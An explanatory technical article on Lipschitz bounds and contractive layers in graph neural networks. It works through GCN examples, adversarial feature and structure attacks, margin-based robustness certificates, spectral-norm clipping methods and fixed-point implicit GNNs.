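# Lipschitz control and contractive layers in graph neural networks

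## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and the Lipschitz constant

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, such as people, papers or proteins, and edges that join them, such as friendships, citations or physical interactions. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's own vector with its neighbours' vectors, then uses the final vectors to make predictions, such as the topic of each paper. Small changes to the input, accidental or malicious, can alter these predictions. The Lipschitz constant of a network bounds how far its output can move when its input moves by a given amount, so researchers have proposed keeping it small as a defence. They usually do this by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix, and they call a layer contractive if it never enlarges a difference between two inputs. How well a small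 Lipschitz constant protects a prediction depends on whether the node data or the edges change, how the change is measured, and how clear-cut the original prediction was.

### A GCN layer on three papers

The input to a GNN has two parts. The node features are numbers that describe each node, and the feature matrix X holds them, one row per node. The adjacency matrix A records the edges: its entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A layer then performs what the field calls message passing. For every node it gathers the neighbours' vectors, merges them with the node's own vector and puts the result through a learned function. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simple layer of this type, the graph convolutional network or GCN:

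σ(ÂXW)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a nonlinearity, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is a normalised version of A. To build it, one adds an edge from every node to itself (a self-loop), counts the edges dᵢ at each node i, including the self-loop, and sets the entry for connected nodes i and j to 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). Multiplying X by Â replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours', which is close to an average.

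Suppose there are three papers, P, Q and R, with a citation link between P and Q and another between Q and R. The vocabulary has two words, "gene" and "proof", and a feature is 1 if the paper contains the word. With self-loops, P and R have two edges each and Q has three. P's new vector is therefore 1/2 of its own features plus 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 of Q's. In this example, W has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

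| Paper | Features (gene, proof) | After Â | After W | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0.91, 0.41) | (0.91, −0.50) | (0.91, 0) |
| Q | (1, 1) | (0.74, 0.74) | (0.74, 0) | (0.74, 0) |
| R | (0, 1) | (0.41, 0.91) | (0.41, 0.50) | (0.41, 0.50) |

After the first multiplication, P has a nonzero entry for "proof" because Q contains that word, even though P does not. R does not influence P yet. A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors with its own weights, so R's features reach P through Q. The last layer gives each node one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

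Cora, a standard test graph, has 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 word features and belongs to one of seven topics. Kipf and Welling classified the papers with a two-layer graph neural network, training on 20 labelled papers per topic.

### Noise, feature attacks and structure attacks

Random noise is unintentional, as when a scanner misreads a page and the word "proof" drops out of R's row. In a feature attack, somebody changes the features deliberately, as when a spammer adds innocuous words to a profile so that the classifier labels the account as genuine. A structure attack adds or removes edges, and the standard example is buying fake friendships on a social network. According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a feature attack leaves every node's neighbourhood unchanged, while a structure attack changes the normalised adjacency matrix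 but not the features.

Changing one node's words or links can also change the vectors of other nodes. Adding the word "gene" to R moves Q's vector after one layer from (0.74, 0) to (1.15, 0) and R's from (0.41, 0.50) to (0.91, 0). If we instead leave R's words alone and delete the link between Q and R, P's vector moves from (0.91, 0) to (1, 0). P keeps all its words and links, but its vector changes because Q has lost an edge and the normalisation divides by Q's edge count. An attacker can exploit this. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account that he does not control. The attacker has a budget, which caps the total number of features and edges he can flip.

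Noise usually affects a network much less than an attack of the same size. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that damaging perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A network can therefore do well on noisy data and still fail under attack. A Lipschitz bound applies to both noise and attacks because it holds for every perturbation of a given size, but it describes the worst case, so it can greatly overestimate the effect of noise.

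Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes the graph after the network is trained, and the weights stay fixed. For example, a fraudster might send small payments to reputable accounts so that a bank's trained fraud detector classifies him as reputable. In a poisoning attack, he makes those payments before the bank trains the detector, so the altered graph also affects the weights. The two kinds of attack are hard to separate on a single large graph. Zügner and colleagues note that node classifiers usually train on the whole graph, including unlabelled test nodes, so an attack on the test nodes is also an attack on the training data. They therefore consider evasion with fixed weights unrealistic in this setting.

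In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a GCN both with its weights fixed and after retraining on the altered graph. They tuned the GCN on clean data, picked 50 correctly classified target nodes per experiment, and allowed each attack one change per target. The targets included the ten nodes with the most edges, which are harder to attack and which earlier evaluations had tended to underrepresent. On Cora, six established attacks made the GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of the targets with fixed weights and 29% to 33% after retraining. A simple baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, without using gradients, caused misclassification of 13% with fixed weights and 15% after retraining.

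Results like these depend on the strength of the attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence holds against known attacks, then weakens under stronger or merely better-tuned ones. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the model's robustness, but a failed attack proves little. A robustness certificate gives a lower bound, a size of change below which no attack can succeed. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this contrast to separate the literature on attacks from the literature on certificates.

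### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. The Euclidean norm of a vector is its length. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the Euclidean norm of the matrix unrolled into one long vector. It is the usual way to measure a change in the feature matrix.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It equals the largest singular value, where the singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The weight matrix W of the three papers turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), multiplying its length by 0.71, and turns (1, −1) into (1, −2), multiplying its length by 1.58. The largest factor for any vector is 1.62, the spectral norm of W. Its other singular value is 0.62. The Frobenius norm is the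 square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √3 ≈ 1.73, so it is never less than the spectral norm, and it can be much larger for large matrices. For example, the identity matrix of size 16, which leaves every vector unchanged, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 4.

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ ≤ L · ‖X − X′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs X and X′. The function is contractive if L is at most 1, and strictly contractive if L is below 1. For a linear layer that multiplies its input by W, the constant in the Euclidean norm is exactly the spectral norm of W. ReLU has constant 1.

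Adding "gene" to paper R changed the input by 1 in Frobenius norm and the layer's output by 0.82. This trial shows only that L is at least 0.82. Proving that a layer is contractive requires proving the inequality for every pair of inputs. *A General Recipe for Contractive Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof, 2024) does this for two common layers by capping the spectral norms of their weights at a level that depends on the graph. Its definition of contractiveness compares a feature matrix with a noisy copy on the same graph, so the edges stay fixed.

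It makes no sense, then, to speak of "the" Lipschitz constant of a GNN without two further pieces of information.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. The constant of W is 1.62 in the Euclidean norm, which measures a vector's length, but 2 in the ℓ₁ norm, which sums the absolute values of its entries. Dividing W by 1.62 makes it contractive in the Euclidean norm but leaves its ℓ₁ constant at about 1.24. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls a map contractive only with respect to a stated norm.

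A Lipschitz bound also depends on which input varies. A bound for changes to the features with the edges fixed does not apply to changes to the edges with the features fixed. In the product ÂXW, X multiplies any change in Â, so the effect of deleting an edge grows with the size of the features, and no single constant can hold for all X. The Frobenius norm is also not a natural measure of edge changes. Eliasof and colleagues count the altered entries of A, which equals the ℓ₁ norm of the change when A contains only zeros and ones. Deleting one undirected edge alters two entries of A, so the change has size 2 by this measure and √2 in the Frobenius norm, whereas Zügner and colleagues count it once in their budget.

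### From a margin to a certificate

A small Lipschitz constant keeps the scores from moving far, but whether the prediction changes also depends on its margin m, the winning score minus the runner-up's. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) combines the Lipschitz constant and the margin into a certificate. The paper defines the margin as the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified input, but the argument is the same.

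Fix the edges and the weights. Suppose that the map from features to a node's class scores is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, and perturb the features by a matrix of Frobenius norm r. The score vector then moves by some vector Δ of length at most L·r. Let y be the winning class and j any other. The lead of y over j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a vector of given length, this difference is largest in size when the two entries are equal and opposite and all the others are zero, and it then comes to √2 times the length. So the lead can shrink by at most √2·L·r. It was at least m at the start. Hence no class can overtake y as long as

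r < m / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The scores are those before the softmax, the final step that converts them into probabilities. Softmax does not change which class has the highest score, and Tsuzuku and colleagues leave it out of the calculation.

With m = 1.2 and L = 1, the radius is 1.2/1.414 ≈ 0.85. Suppose the winning score is 2.0 and the runner-up's is 0.8. The smallest change that ties them lowers the first by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6. This moves the score vector by √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85, and since L = 1, an attacker must move the features at least that far.

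This guarantee is useful for features that vary continuously, such as sensor readings, but may be useless for word features. Flipping one entry from 0 to 1 is a change of norm 1, which is more than 0.85, so the certificate does not rule out that a single flip changes the prediction. To certify one flip at L = 1, the margin has to exceed 1.41. Flipping k entries, on one node or scattered over the graph, is a change of norm √k and requires a margin above √(2k), about 4.5 for ten flips. A single flip may still fail to change the prediction, because the certificate gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of prediction, and the true distance may be much larger.

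This arithmetic assumes that the features are raw zeros and ones. Kipf and Welling normalise each row of the features before training. If the normalisation divides each row by its sum, adding a word to a paper that already has 20 moves the row by only about 0.05, and a radius of 0.85 would easily cover the flip. But m and L now refer to the rescaled inputs, and a network generally needs a larger L to produce the same margins from such small numbers, so a certified radius is hard to interpret without the scale of the features.

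Changing the norm does not remove the difficulty either. Brau and colleagues give the certificate for any ℓₚ norm. In the ℓ₁ norm, the √2 disappears and the radius is m/L, so a margin of 1.2 with an ℓ₁ constant of 1 would certify one flip. However, the ℓ₁ constant differs from the ℓ₂ constant, and for the matrix W it was larger.

Shrinking the weights to reduce L enlarges the radius only if the margin does not shrink along with L. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that uniform rescaling reduces the margin and L by the same factor.

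Brau and colleagues also stress that a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct, since a confidently wrong prediction stays wrong throughout its radius. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test cases that are both correctly classified and certified at a chosen radius. The derivation above applies only to evasion attacks that alter the features. In a poisoning attack, the network retrains on the altered data, which changes m and L, so a radius computed from the old weights no longer applies. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* develops separate certificates for that case.

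### From image classifiers to graphs

GNNs used contraction maps well before researchers worried about attacks on them. According to Kipf and Welling, the GNNs of Gori and colleagues in 2005 and Scarselli and colleagues in 2009 applied a contraction map repeatedly until the node vectors reached a fixed point. Later designs dropped the requirement that the map be a contraction. Limiting Lipschitz constants to improve robustness began in image classification. According to Brau and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image could change a network's classification, and suggested the networks' very large Lipschitz bounds as a preliminary explanation. In response, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017, which are trained with a penalty that pulls all singular values of a weight matrix towards 1.

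Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known tool of this family in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, to stabilise the training of image generators. In these systems a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, and training goes wrong when the discriminator's output changes too sharply with its input. They divided each of its weight matrices by a quickly computed estimate of the matrix's spectral norm. This bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole discriminator by 1. They preferred this to fixing the Frobenius norm because a matrix with a fixed Frobenius norm responds most strongly to its input when only one singular value is nonzero, and it then passes on a single feature. Dividing by the spectral norm limits the largest singular value without restricting how many others are nonzero.

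Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks directly for robustness. At each training step, their Lipschitz-margin training computes an upper bound on L and adds √2·c times this bound to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius to be certified. The correct class must still score highest after this addition. On a small image network, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. With ordinary training, a standard attack needed a median change of 0.97 to succeed, about 80 times the certified radius, so the certificate was correct but almost useless. Most of this gap came from the computed bound on L, which was roughly 40 times their estimate of the true constant.

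Tsuzuku and colleagues' comparison on a larger network, trained to read photographed house numbers, matters more for what followed. Under attacks of size 0.5, Lipschitz-margin training kept 55% accuracy, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. Spectral norm regularisation, which penalises large spectral norms but ignores margins, kept 20%, about the same as plain weight decay at 21%. On this evidence, penalising spectral norms alone gave almost no protection against attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Their method enlarges the margins, and it also takes account of the normalisation layers, which in the other networks can cancel the limits on the weights.

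Eliasof and colleagues cite the margin certificate as a natural starting point for GNNs and observe that earlier Lipschitz work on GNNs had varied only the node features. They define a GNN as robust if every node keeps its predicted class under any feature change up to one size combined with any edge change up to another. Image classification had offered no precedent for handling edge changes, because every image has the same pixel grid and an attacker can change only the pixel values.

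## When a single layer is contractive

Two matrices determine how much a GNN layer can enlarge a change in the node features: the weight matrix W, which training adjusts, and the propagation matrix, which comes from the graph. Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof combine them in one condition. They write the GCN layer as σ(AXW), hold the edges fixed, and prove that the layer is contractive if

‖W‖ ≤ 1/‖A‖.

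The proof works for any fixed propagation matrix A, raw or normalised. Both norms in the condition are spectral norms.

### The proof for a GCN layer

Let X and X* be two feature matrices with difference ε. An activation with Lipschitz constant 1, such as ReLU or tanh, cannot enlarge a difference, so it is enough to compare AXW with AX*W, which differ by AεW. It remains to show that AεW is never larger than ε.

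The difficulty is that A multiplies ε from the left and W from the right. The proof therefore stacks the columns of ε into one long vector, vec(ε), whose Euclidean length equals the Frobenius norm of ε. A standard identity then replaces the two multiplications with one:

vec(AεW) = (Wᵀ ⊗ A) vec(ε)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product. To form Wᵀ ⊗ A, one replaces each entry of Wᵀ with that entry times the whole matrix A. The result is enormous, but nobody has to compute it, because its singular values are simply the products of a singular value of W and a singular value of A. The largest is ‖W‖‖A‖, and so

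‖AεW‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖A‖ ‖ε‖.

If ‖W‖ ≤ 1/‖A‖, the right-hand side is at most ‖ε‖, which completes the proof. Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof write W ⊗ A without the transpose, but this error doesn't affect the result because W and Wᵀ have the same singular values.

The condition is stated only as sufficient, but without the activation it is also necessary. There is a unit vector u that A stretches by a factor of ‖A‖, and a unit row vector vᵀ that W stretches by a factor of ‖W‖. The perturbation ε = uvᵀ has norm 1 and AεW has norm ‖A‖‖W‖, so the layer is contractive only if this product is less than 1. The condition remains necessary with tanh, because tanh is almost the identity near zero.

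With ReLU, whether the layer's constant is still exactly ‖A‖‖W‖ depends on W. The constant equals this product if some input makes every entry of AXW positive, because ReLU then leaves small changes around that input unchanged. Such an input exists whenever W is invertible and every node has at least one edge or a self-loop. In the example with papers P, Q and R, the weight matrix is invertible and the normalised matrix Â has norm 1, as shown below. That layer's constant is therefore 1.62, so it is not contractive, even though adding "gene" to R moved the output by only 0.82.

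For other weight matrices, the condition is stricter than necessary. If W has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), every node holds a number t and its negative −t before the activation, and ReLU sets at least one of them to zero. When t changes, the resulting pair changes by at most the same amount, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is ‖A‖. But the spectral norm of W is √2, so the condition requires weights about 1.41 times smaller than necessary. The condition can also be too strict when the attacker can make only certain changes. For example, an attacker who can only flip word features between 0 and 1 may be unable to produce the perturbation uvᵀ.

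The proof establishes non-expansion, not strict contraction. A layer that copies its input satisfies the definition but passes on all noise at full size, so the result does not imply that perturbations shrink. Strict contraction requires a lower threshold, κ/‖A‖ for some κ below 1. The difference matters when a network applies the same layer until its output stops changing.

### How the graph sets the threshold

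In a star graph with four leaves, a central node is connected to each leaf and there are no other edges. Without self-loops or normalisation, each node receives the sum of its neighbours' features. If the centre's feature rises by 1, each leaf's sum rises by 1, so the overall change has length √4 = 2. No perturbation of length 1 produces a larger change, so ‖A‖ = 2 and the threshold for ‖W‖ is 0.5.

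The same reasoning shows that if a node has k neighbours, ‖A‖ is at least √k. One account with 10,000 friends therefore lowers the threshold to 0.01 or less. All nodes share the same W, so this limit also applies to accounts with two friends, even though their features would not be amplified nearly as much.

Kipf and Welling's normalisation removes the problem because it makes ‖Â‖ = 1 on every graph, so the threshold is 1. Dividing each row of the adjacency matrix with self-loops by its sum gives a matrix P that replaces each node's features with the average over the node and its neighbours. Averaging cannot increase a feature's largest absolute value, so no eigenvalue of P exceeds 1 in absolute value. A feature that is the same at every node is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Â has the same eigenvalues as P and is symmetric, so its spectral norm equals its largest absolute eigenvalue,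 which is 1.

For the standard GCN, then, the condition is ‖W‖ ≤ 1, whatever the graph. Miyato and colleagues already imposed this limit on each layer of their image networks. The graph-dependent threshold matters only for layers that use other propagation matrices. If a layer uses the raw adjacency matrix A, an attacker who adds edges can also raise ‖A‖ above the value used to set the threshold.

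Row normalisation, which uses P itself, can amplify perturbations. P is generally not symmetric, so its spectral norm can exceed its largest eigenvalue, which is 1. In the star with self-loops, each leaf averages itself with the centre. Raising the centre's feature by 1 moves all four leaves by 1/2 and the centre by 1/5, for a total change of √1.04 ≈ 1.02. The worst perturbation grows by a factor of 1.18, so the threshold is about 0.85. With 100 leaves, raising the centre alone produces a change of 5. Averaging is non-expansive when measured by the largest change at any node, but not in the Frobenius norm, which combines the changes at all the nodes.

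### GraphConv and its two weight matrices

Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof treat a second layer, GraphConv, which has separate weights for a node's own features and for its neighbours':

σ(XW₁ + ÃXW₂)

Here Ã is the adjacency matrix without self-loops. The proof follows the same path. The Kronecker identity applies to each term, and the triangle inequality bounds the length of the sum by the sum of the lengths. The layer is therefore contractive if

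‖W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖Ã‖ ≤ 1.

The triangle inequality makes this condition a looser description of the layer than the GCN condition, because it adds the worst cases of the two terms as if one perturbation could always cause both. On the four-leaf star, let W₁ = diag(1, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 0.5), where diag lists the entries of a diagonal matrix. The layer copies each node's first feature and replaces its second with half the sum of its neighbours' second features. Neither feature affects the other, and each has a worst gain of 1, so the layer is contractive, but the left-hand side of the condition is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

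To enforce the condition, one has to divide the allowance of 1 between the two terms. Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof introduce a coefficient α between 0 and 1 and write a weighted version:

α‖W₁‖ + (1 − α)‖W₂‖‖Ã‖ ≤ 1

The weighted condition is not equivalent to the original for contractivity, although they say it is. On the star with α = 0.5, if W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ is half the identity, the weighted sum is exactly 1. But changing the centre's features by 2 and each leaf's by 1 changes the outputs by 4 and 2, so the layer doubles the perturbation. At α = 0, the weighted condition places no limit on W₁ at all.

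The error does not affect the algorithm, which enforces two separate bounds, ‖W₁‖ ≤ α and ‖W₂‖ ≤ (1 − α)/‖Ã‖, that together imply the original condition. The paper leaves α open, although it has a large effect on what the layer can do. An α near 1 nearly removes the neighbours' contribution, and an α near 0 nearly removes that of the node's own features. On the star, α = 0.5 limits ‖W₁‖ to 0.5 and ‖W₂‖ to 0.25.

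### Clipping the singular values

The algorithm that enforces these bounds has three steps:

1. Decompose the weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition (SVD). U and V are orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and S holds the singular values on its diagonal.
2. Replace every singular value above the threshold τ with τ and leave the others as they are.
3. Multiply the three matrices together again to obtain the new weights.

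For a GCN layer, the clipping threshold is τ = 1/‖A‖. In the star example, τ = 0.5, so clipping the singular values of W = diag(1.5, 0.3) gives diag(0.5, 0.3). Before clipping, raising the centre's first feature by 1 changes that feature by 1.5 at each of the four leaves, a total change of 3 in Euclidean norm. After clipping, each leaf changes by 0.5, and the total is 1. The second feature's worst gain stays at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 because 0.3 is already below the threshold.

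Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) prove in *SingularClip* that clipping a matrix's singular values to a range is the smallest change to the matrix, in Frobenius norm, that brings them all into that range. They clip periodically during training and report that tighter ranges can cause a larger drop in performance immediately after a clip. Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof do not specify when to clip. The remaining weights can adapt to the limit if clipping follows every training step, whereas clipping once, after training, can remove something that later layers rely on.

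The paper presents the method as a way to make any GNN contractive, but derives conditions for only two layers. The proof does not carry over to attention layers, which compute edge weights from the node features, because X and X* then lead to different propagation matrices and the difference of the outputs is no longer AεW. The paper also claims that clipping stabilises GNNs without sacrificing expressive power, but supports this with neither a theorem nor a measurement. It contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence on accuracy, noise or attacks. Its contribution is a correct and easily checked sufficient condition for contractivity.

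### Other ways to limit the spectral norm

Clipping is one of several methods, and they leave different weights behind. The table applies four of them to the star example.

| Method | diag(1.5, 0.3) becomes | Keeps the norm at or below 0.5? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, one step of strength 0.1 | diag(1.35, 0.3) | No | Estimating the largest singular value |
| Division by the spectral norm, then scaling by 0.5 | diag(0.5, 0.1) | Yes, if the norm is exact | Estimating the largest singular value |
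| Clipping | diag(0.5, 0.3) | Yes | A full SVD |
| Orthonormal weights, scaled by 0.5 | diag(0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Restoring orthogonality during training |

A penalty adds a term to the training loss. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews the version that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, in which the term is λ/2 times the sum of the squared spectral norms of all layers. This term pushes each layer's largest singular value down at every step, but the rest of the loss may push it back up. Whether a layer ends up contractive depends on λ, and no value of λ guarantees it. Measuring the norms after training shows which layers are contractive.

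Dividing by the spectral norm gives a guarantee, but it shrinks every singular value by the same factor. In the example, the second feature loses two thirds of its weight even though it didn't need to be reduced. The term "clipping" can be misleading, because one earlier method for clipping the spectral norm scales all the parameters, according to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025).

Both methods need the largest singular value, and power iteration is the usual way to estimate it. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. For a C × C matrix, each round takes about C² operations and an SVD takes about C³, so power iteration saves much computation only when the layer is wide.

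Power iteration approaches the true norm from below. Starting from a vector with equal entries, the first estimate for diag(1.5, 0.3) is 1.08. Dividing the matrix by 1.08 instead of 1.5 and scaling by 0.5 leaves a norm of 0.69, well above the threshold. A second iteration raises the estimate to 1.499 and lowers the norm to 0.5004. That is close enough for most purposes, but a certificate strictly needs an upper bound on the norm. It also needs an upper bound on ‖A‖, since an underestimate makes the threshold too high.

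In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to limit a weight matrix's spectral norm. Their "spectral hammer" uses power iteration to find the largest singular value and resets only that one to the cap. It fails if several singular values exceed the cap. For example, with a cap of 0.5, diag(1.5, 1.2) becomes diag(0.5, 1.2), whose norm is 1.2. Their "spectral soft cap" approximates true clipping without an SVD. It applies odd polynomials, such as x − αx³, to the matrix using only multiplications, which changes the singular values but not the singular vectors U or V. They prove that the soft cap keeps the norm below the cap when training uses Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. They give no such guarantee for the more common AdamW.

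They also compared the methods in 2,400 training runs on image classifiers and small language models. With Muon, division by the spectral norm and the soft cap gave the lowest loss for a given Lipschitz bound. With AdamW, only the hammer was competitive. None of these runs involved a graph, so they show little about GNNs beyond the possibility that the optimiser may matter as much as the constraint.

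Orthonormal weights fix every singular value at 1, or at τ after scaling, so no direction is amplified beyond the limit or fades away. Odd polynomials work here too, since applying 1.5x − 0.5x³ repeatedly moves a singular value of 0.3 to 0.44, 0.61, 0.80 and so on towards 1. With orthonormal weights, however, the layer can no longer suppress an irrelevant feature by giving it a small weight, which is why the example ends with equal weights on both features. A later section covers experiments with such weights on noisy and attacked features.

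All the other methods let the small singular values shrink towards zero. Kastner and colleagues show that this slows learning when the training task keeps changing, so they clip singular values from below as well as from above. They argue that the shrinkage is usually harmless when the task stays the same, as it does for a GNN trained once on one citation graph. Their ranges allow singular values of up to 2 or 4, so clipping to them would not make a layer contractive.

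### Contraction as a guarantee of a fixed point

The early GNNs that used contraction maps needed them for their output to exist at all. In 2009, Scarselli, Gori and colleagues, in *The Graph Neural Network Model*, repeated one update, always with the same weights, until the node vectors, or states, stopped changing, and only then made predictions. This only makes sense if the states settle, and settle at the same point wherever they start. By Banach's fixed-point theorem they do so if the update F satisfies

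‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ μ ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y and some μ below 1. Every update then shrinks the distance to the fixed point by at least the factor μ. At μ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the distance to less than 1% of its initial value. Scarselli and colleagues use the same property in training. Under strict contraction, a small change in the weights cannot make the states jump to a different fixed point, so the output varies smoothly with the weights and gradient descent works.

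A Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 does not guarantee a fixed point. *Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example x = ReLU(x + 1). The right-hand side has Lipschitz constant 1, but no x solves the equation, and iterating from 0 produces 1, 2, 3 and so on. Weights clipped at exactly 1/‖A‖ can produce this behaviour.

Scarselli and colleagues enforce strict contraction in two ways. In their linear model, each neighbour's state is multiplied by a matrix whose entries come from a second neural network with bounded outputs. They scale this matrix by μ and divide it by the dimension of the state vector and by the number of neighbours of the sending node. The total influence of any node on all its neighbours is then at most μ in the ℓ₁ norm, whatever the weights. In their nonlinear model, an arbitrary network computes the messages and no such rescaling is available,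 so they penalise the norm of the update's matrix of derivatives whenever it exceeds μ. The penalty encourages contraction but does not guarantee it, and it controls the derivatives only at states that occur during training. It must also be differentiated, although they point out that few terms exceed μ in practice, which limits the extra computation.

Gu and colleagues revived the idea with a network whose states X solve

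X = φ(WXA + B),

where φ is the activation and B depends on the features. They store nodes as columns, so W stands on the left. The solution can draw on information from the entire graph, whereas a GCN with T layers sees only T steps away. Their sufficient condition for a unique solution is λ(A) · λ(|W|) < 1, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W, and λ, the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue, is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries.

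For some graphs, this condition is far weaker than contraction. In a directed graph without cycles, λ(A) = 0, so every W is allowed. Messages stop after finitely many steps because every path ends, even if each step enlarges them. Gu and colleagues also present contraction as a special case of their condition, but this is false in the spectral norm. For example, rotating the states by 45 degrees and scaling them by 0.9 is a strict contraction, and on a single node with a self-loop it guarantees a unique solution. But all entries of |W| are then about 0.64, so λ(|W|) ≈ 1.27, which violates the condition.

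Gu and colleagues' condition is awkward to enforce during training, so they use a stricter one. After every training step, they project W so that the absolute values in each row sum to at most κ/λ(A), with κ = 0.95 by default. For an undirected graph, λ(A) equals the spectral norm of A, so this bound depends on the graph in the same way as Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof's threshold. But the two use different norms of W. With normalised A, a W whose two rows are both (0.95, 0) satisfies Gu and colleagues' bound, yet its spectral norm is 1.34. The fixed point exists and is unique, but a single update can still enlarge the difference between two states in Frobenius norm.

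*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) objects that restricting W also restricts which fixed points the network can reach. Gu and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that, for activations such as ReLU, any W satisfying the eigenvalue condition can be rescaled to satisfy the stricter row-sum condition without changing the network's predictions. The row-sum condition therefore restricts the network's predictions no more than the eigenvalue condition does. It also doesn't reduce the network's sensitivity, because the rescaling moves the factors removed from W into the input and output maps.

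The choice of constraint also affects accuracy. *TorchDEQ* (2023) reports that a clipped form of spectral normalisation made the network of Gu and colleagues considerably more stable and raised its macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over classes, by more than four points. Other designs ensure a fixed point in other ways. *IGNN-Solver* (2024) describes a common approach that builds W from an orthogonal matrix so that the relevant eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 1. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) lists models with linear updates, whose equilibrium one can control analytically, and models that define the states as the minimum of a convex function.

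None of these guarantees limits the effect of a feature attack in the way that the GCN condition does, because they concern changes in the states while the features stay fixed. Suppose an update has constant μ with respect to the states and constant b with respect to the features. If the features change by r, the two fixed points x and x′ satisfy ‖x − x′‖ ≤ μ‖x − x′‖ + b·r, and therefore

‖x − x′‖ ≤ b·r / (1 − μ).

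At μ = 0.95 the bound is 20 times b·r, and some networks reach it. In a network with one feature per node, a weight of 0.95, the propagation matrix Â and positive states, a change in B along Â's leading eigenvector grows by a factor of exactly 20. Every update is strictly contractive with respect to the states, but the change still grows because each update adds the perturbed features again, whereas a GCN layer receives them once.

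## Bounds for the whole network, and training under them

If every layer of a GCN is contractive, so is the whole network, because no layer enlarges the difference it receives from the one before. More generally, Lipschitz constants multiply. Take two feature matrices on the same graph. The first layer enlarges their difference by a factor of at most ‖Â‖‖W₁‖, the second enlarges the result by at most ‖Â‖‖W₂‖, and so on. A network with T layers therefore has

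L ≤ ‖Â‖‖W₁‖ · ‖Â‖‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Â‖‖W_T‖.

For the standard GCN, ‖Â‖ = 1, so this product bound is the product of the weight norms. Biases do not affect it because they cancel in the difference between two outputs. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) uses the same argument for layers that each contain a small multi-layer network.

A layer with norm 2 can be offset by another with norm 0.5, so capping every layer's norm at 1 restricts training more than a contractive network requires. But small excesses above 1 compound across layers. The weight matrix from the example of the three papers has norm 1.62, and ten layers with that matrix have a product bound of about 123.

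### How far the product bound can be from the truth

The product bound is exact only if the change that one layer amplifies most comes out in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. The table lists three two-layer GCNs that use ReLU and the propagation matrix Â.

| W₁ | W₂ | Product bound | Norm of W₁W₂ | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0.1) | diag(2, 0.1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| diag(2, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 2) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
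| row (1, −1) | column (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first network, both layers amplify the first feature, so the bound is exact. In the second, each layer amplifies the feature that the other suppresses, and the bound is 20 times too high. With a margin of 1.2, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.21 for this network, while the true constant would certify 4.2.

The norm of the product of the weight matrices gives the right answer for the first two networks, but not for the third. Ignoring the graph, the third network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The matrix product is zero because the two paths cancel, but ReLU passes only one path at a time, so |x| changes as fast as x does.

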